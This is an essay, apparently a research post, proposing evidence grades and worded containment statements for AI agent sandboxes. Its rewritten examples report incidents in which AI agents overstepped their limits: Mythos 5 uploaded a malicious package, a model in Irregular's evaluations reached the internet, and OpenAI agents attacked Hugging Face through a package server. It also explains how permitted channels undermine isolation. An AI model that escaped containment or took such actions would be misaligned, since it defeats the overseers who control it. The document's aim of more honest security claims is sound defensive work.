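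The "tested" grade requires counts because even 18 failed attacks in a row are compatible with an attack success rate of about 15%. A Common Criteria certificate could support this grade if the evaluators tested the property in question and the public report lists the attacks they tried.

An open prize is not enough to call a sandbox "attacked", because it doesn't show how hard anyone tried. The outsiders' report should state who paid them, what information they had and what they were not allowed to try. It should include attacks that worked, even if the developer has since fixed the flaws.

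A developer can add the mark "proved" to a grade, as in "checked; kernel integrity proved". The mark covers one property of one component, and it requires a proof that a computer can check and a list of the proof's assumptions. It never replaces "checked", because a proof about a kernel can't establish that a particular machine is running the verified configuration, or that its owner hasn't shared a folder containing passwords. The component loses the mark when its code changes, until somebody updates the proof, and on any hardware that breaks one of the assumptions.

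### What lowers a grade

Specialists in safety arguments use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types, which should affect a grade in different ways:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an escape. The developer should withdraw the statement until the flaw is fixed.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. If an agent could have altered the logs of a test, for example, the test shouldn't count until somebody repeats it with protected logs.
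- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of evidence from a previous version of a system. The grade should fall to the highest one whose evidence still applies.

The most common events would have these effects:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Somebody adds a folder, address, credential or tool | "Intended" until somebody repeats the check |
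| The developer updates the boundary | "Intended" until somebody repeats the check, then "tested" once the recorded attacks have failed again; "attacked" only when outsiders return |
| The developer misses a patch for a flaw that the stated adversary could use | Statement withdrawn until the patch is in place |
| A more capable model comes out | No change for the adversary named in the statement; "checked" for a claim about current models |
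| The operator gives the agent itself a new model | "Checked", if the agent is the adversary |

These rules should not give developers a reason to delay patches to keep a grade. Customers of FIPS-validated products sometimes have to choose between applying a patch and keeping a validated product. Under these rules, a developer who skips a necessary patch loses the whole claim, while applying it means repeating the tests, which a script can largely do.

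Replacing an agent's model can change how willing the agent is to cause harm, as well as how skilled it is. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An operator can't assume that every replacement will be less willing to cause harm.

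AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a process much like withdrawing and renewing a containment statement. After its incident in July, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and committed to tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On October 1, it announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. A renewed statement would name the new controls and carry the new date. Its grade would depend on how those controls had been checked, since the old evidence was about a different environment.

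### The weakest necessary part

A claim usually depends on several components with different amounts of evidence behind them. Capping the claim at its weakest necessary part, as Singh and colleagues propose, works as follows. They first grade each relevant kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and avoid numerical scores because these would imply more precision than the evidence usually has. For a claim *D*, they then identify Rel(*D*), the set of dimensions whose failure would be enough, individually, to invalidate the argument. If *e*(*d*) is the grade of dimension *d*, the highest grade the whole claim can have is:

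L(*D*) = the minimum of *e*(*d*) over every *d* in Rel(*D*)

A sandbox's overall containment grade is its lowest grade on any dimension, so improving the other dimensions doesn't raise it. If two dimensions tie for the lowest, both have to improve. Unclear evidence counts as no evidence.

One of their examples is an agent that performs well on simulated websites and tools. The records of its behaviour may be complete and the results easy to reproduce, so both of those dimensions are strong. But the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts gets the grade "absent", because there is no evidence that the permission controls would contain it there. The narrower claim that the agent completed its tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox can still have good support.

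The same rule works for the evidence grades proposed here, with "no evidence" ranked below "intended". The necessary parts are the boundary, every gap in its coverage, and every permitted channel through which the property could fail.

Suppose outsiders have attacked a platform's hypervisor and the developer has tested its network proxy, but nobody has examined a package server that the agent can also use. The claim that data can't leave is only "intended" because of the package server. An afternoon spent checking that server could raise the grade to "checked", which another month of attacks on the hypervisor wouldn't do.

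Layers need slightly different treatment. If a container runs inside a microVM, an agent has to defeat both to reach the host, so containment holds as long as either layer does. The pair can therefore take the higher of their two grades, but only if the layers fail independently. Singh and colleagues warn that controls that depend on the same sensor, clock or source of authority can fail together. If the same stolen password can switch off both layers, they should count as one.

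The rule is a cautious policy about what people may claim, not an estimate of the probability that a sandbox will hold. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades for every part don't prove that the parts are sufficient together. The result also depends on an honest list of necessary parts. They require a reason specific to the claim for including or excluding each part, and they forbid dropping one because its grade is inconvenient.

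Applied strictly, the rule would leave most current products at "intended", often because of a single unchecked channel. The developer can check that channel or narrow the claim so that it no longer depends on it, though the rating may seem harsh if the hypervisor is well tested.

### Four claims rewritten

The following statements put the seven parts into ordinary sentences. In the last two, the operator would fill in the exact versions and dates.

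Anthropic once told users of Claude Code that "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". A version that its documentation can support would be:

> Claude Code 2.1.285 on macOS uses Seatbelt to limit shell commands and the programs they start, if the user has turned the sandbox on and set Claude Code to exit when the sandbox can't start. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks, or commands exempted from it. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, write to the working folder and connect to approved domains. The adversary is an agent misled by planted text, with no macOS flaw to exploit. The sandbox should stop the agent's commands from changing files outside the working folder. The evidence level is "intended", based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026. This statement is void after any update or change of settings.

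The statement excludes commands that run as exceptions because including them would make it depend on the user's judgement, and a user's approval is a weak limit. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew.

A user could raise the grade to "checked" in a few minutes. They would try to write a file outside the working folder, first with a direct command and then through a script, and save the results with the version and settings. A colleague with a different computer would have to repeat the test.

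A company with a microVM platform might advertise that every agent runs "in its own secure microVM". For the self-hosted version of E2B, the measurements by Andronchik and Lokhmakov support something narrower:

> Self-hosted E2B, with its default settings, runs each sandbox in a Firecracker 1.14.1 microVM with its own kernel. The boundary covers all code inside the microVM but not the software that manages the sandboxes. Network connections, and any files or credentials that the operator supplies, are permitted channels that nobody has assessed for this statement. The adversary is hostile code that has no unpublished flaw to exploit and runs on the operator's own trusted machine, with no other customers present. The microVM should stop that code from taking control of the host through Firecracker. This claim has been checked on one rented server (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, May 2026). The statement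 is void if the operator changes the Firecracker version or turns on the PCI transport, or if somebody publishes another flaw that the code could use.

The grade is "checked" because the researchers confirmed that the sandbox had its own kernel and that a filter limited every Firecracker thread to 55 system calls. They deliberately didn't replay known attacks, so the grade isn't "tested". The claim includes a condition about the PCI transport because this version lacked the fix for a flaw in that transport.

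Other operators would use "intended" until they had repeated the checks on their own machines. The statement also can't cover E2B's hosted service, because outsiders can't see which version of Firecracker runs there, and unclear evidence counts as absent. E2B could publish its own statement for that service.

In the evaluations that went wrong at Irregular, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. Before the runs, the two companies could truthfully have written only this:

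> The test range's network settings, as the evaluation partner configured them for this run, should block all internet connections from every machine the model can control. The model may connect to the fictional targets inside the range. The adversary is a model with hacking skills and without its usual safeguards, working for a day or more. The settings should stop it from reaching any real outside system. The evidence level is "intended" because nobody has tried to reach the internet from inside the range. This statement is void if anyone changes the range or its network.

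A manager who read the second-to-last sentence would have found it hard to approve the run. According to Anthropic, the runs in the incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a check would have taken very little time by comparison. The check would also have disproved the claim instead of raising its grade.

The statement omits the prompt because the prompt enforced nothing. TechTarget quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance as saying "instruction is not containment". The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends testing the emergency shutdown, and an operator could add that test to the statement as a separate claim.

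The last example is the OpenAI environment from which agents attacked Hugging Face. SecurityBrief US describes it as "meant to be isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through an internal server. A fuller statement would have been:

> The agents' commands run in containers that have no direct connection to the internet. All the agents share one permitted channel, an Artifactory package server, which can reach the internet. Nothing prevents one agent from reading what another has written to the server. The adversary is a highly persistent model with hacking skills, running in many simultaneous copies. The containers and the server should let agents install packages but block every other use of the internet. The evidence for this containment is rated "intended" because of the server. This statement is void if the server's version or settings change, if somebody publishes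 a flaw in it, or if a more capable model joins the evaluation.

Outsiders could have attacked the containers for months without raising this grade. Even a check of the server might have found nothing wrong, because a simple probe from inside would have shown that there was no direct connection and that the server delivered packages correctly.

The grade an operator needs therefore depends on the adversary. "Checked" is reasonable for an agent that might make mistakes. If the agent might encounter planted instructions, a developer should also have tested the channels through which data could leave. If the adversary is a skilled hacking model without safeguards, the operator should want "attacked" for every component the model can reach, or remove it, as OpenAI eventually did with Artifactory.

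### Words that need a qualifier

Four common words claim too much, or too little, when they appear alone.

| Word | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Doesn't specify from what | "Shell commands can't write outside the working folder" |
| Secure | Names neither an adversary nor a property | "Should stop an agent misled by planted text from reading stored passwords (checked, November 2026)" |
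| Air-gapped | Means a machine with no network connection, but a reader can't tell whether the speaker is using it that strictly | "The machine has no network connection, and staff carry files in and out on a disk" |
| Escape-proof | Promises that no attack will ever work | "No escapes in 40 runs by a named model, with 100 million tokens per run" |

"Isolated from the host's files" is fine if it's true. "Air-gapped" is never accurate for an agent whose model runs in a provider's data centre. No qualifier makes "escape-proof" acceptable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments, and a company selling sandboxes is unlikely to be better able to guarantee it.

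A careful statement of containment strength can be short. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes environments for testing agents that use computers. On some platforms, firewall rules let the agent connect only to its own machine and its model, and a run stops if those rules fail to install. The Android release has weaker protection. It keeps secrets out of the agent's environment but doesn't confirm that a network filter is in place, and the paper states that the Android measures "reduce exposure but do not establish hard network isolation".

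### Objections

A containment statement could help attackers, since it lists versions, open channels and untested parts. Most of this would be little help to an agent already inside with a command line, because it can find much of the same information itself. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, for example, a single standard command revealed the kernel version in all five products. An outsider choosing a target would learn more from the statement. If it names an old version of Firecracker, the outsider can look up that version's known flaws.

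The objection holds for unfixed flaws and for other people's systems. In its October account of Claude's actions on real websites, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities, but still described four categories of behaviour. A containment statement can also omit details if it notes the omissions and whether they affect the grade. METR did this on the cover of its report on OpenAI, in a sentence on how redaction had affected its conclusions. For a laboratory's internal test range, it may be sensible to give the full statement only to regulators and outside reviewers.

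Cost is less of a problem for the lower grades than for the highest one. Documentation and a check require little beyond staff time. Andronchik and Lokhmakov used only one rented server and published their code for reuse. Developers can also automate some of the record-keeping. For instance, plimsollmark offers a sandbox service that reports which isolation boundary each run executed behind. For the "tested" grade, developers can use SandboxEscapeBench, which is public and costs little to run.

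Small developers will find it much harder to afford the testing needed for the "attacked" grade. Even METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI didn't assess the sandbox's strength. A small company can cite attacks on an engine it shares with larger companies, but those attacks don't cover its own settings and channels. Large companies would therefore tend to have higher grades, even where a small competitor's sandbox is just as strong. The objection is valid for the "attacked" grade, and buyers shouldn't read a lower grade as evidence of a weaker boundary.

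Developers may also start working to improve the grade rather than the containment. A company could hire friendly outsiders, allow them too little time, or narrow its claim until it covers nothing that customers care about. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments often undermine safety cases, and that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reason for dismissing each doubt, so that reviewers can audit it. Whoever writes a containment statement could likewise record why they considered any part of it unnecessary.

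Printing every grade with its adversary, date and document would also help. "Tested against Mythos 5.2, 10 runs, November 2026, report 14" is short enough for a sales page. But Microsoft's customers could read the limits of the Windows NT rating, and many seem to have missed them. Some sellers would shorten the new grades to "attacked and approved", and some buyers would believe them. A vocabulary can only make this shortening easier to spot.

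Finally, tests can go out of date quickly, as the first SandboxEscapeBench results did when newer models came out. The adversary can also improve without a new model. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite an experiment in which researchers improved a hacking agent's performance on a set of security challenges by more than 40%, with at most $36 of computing. A containment statement should therefore name the model and describe its tools and any extra training.

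Automated testing, which OpenAI plans for its research infrastructure, can keep a "tested" grade reasonably current. Developers could rerun their recorded attacks whenever a stronger model or a new version of the sandbox comes out, and perhaps at least every six months even if nothing seems to have changed, although that figure is a guess. Outside attackers can't return for every release, so most "attacked" grades would describe a version that customers no longer run. Developers could still cite the old report with its date, but the current version's grade would usually be "tested" or "checked".
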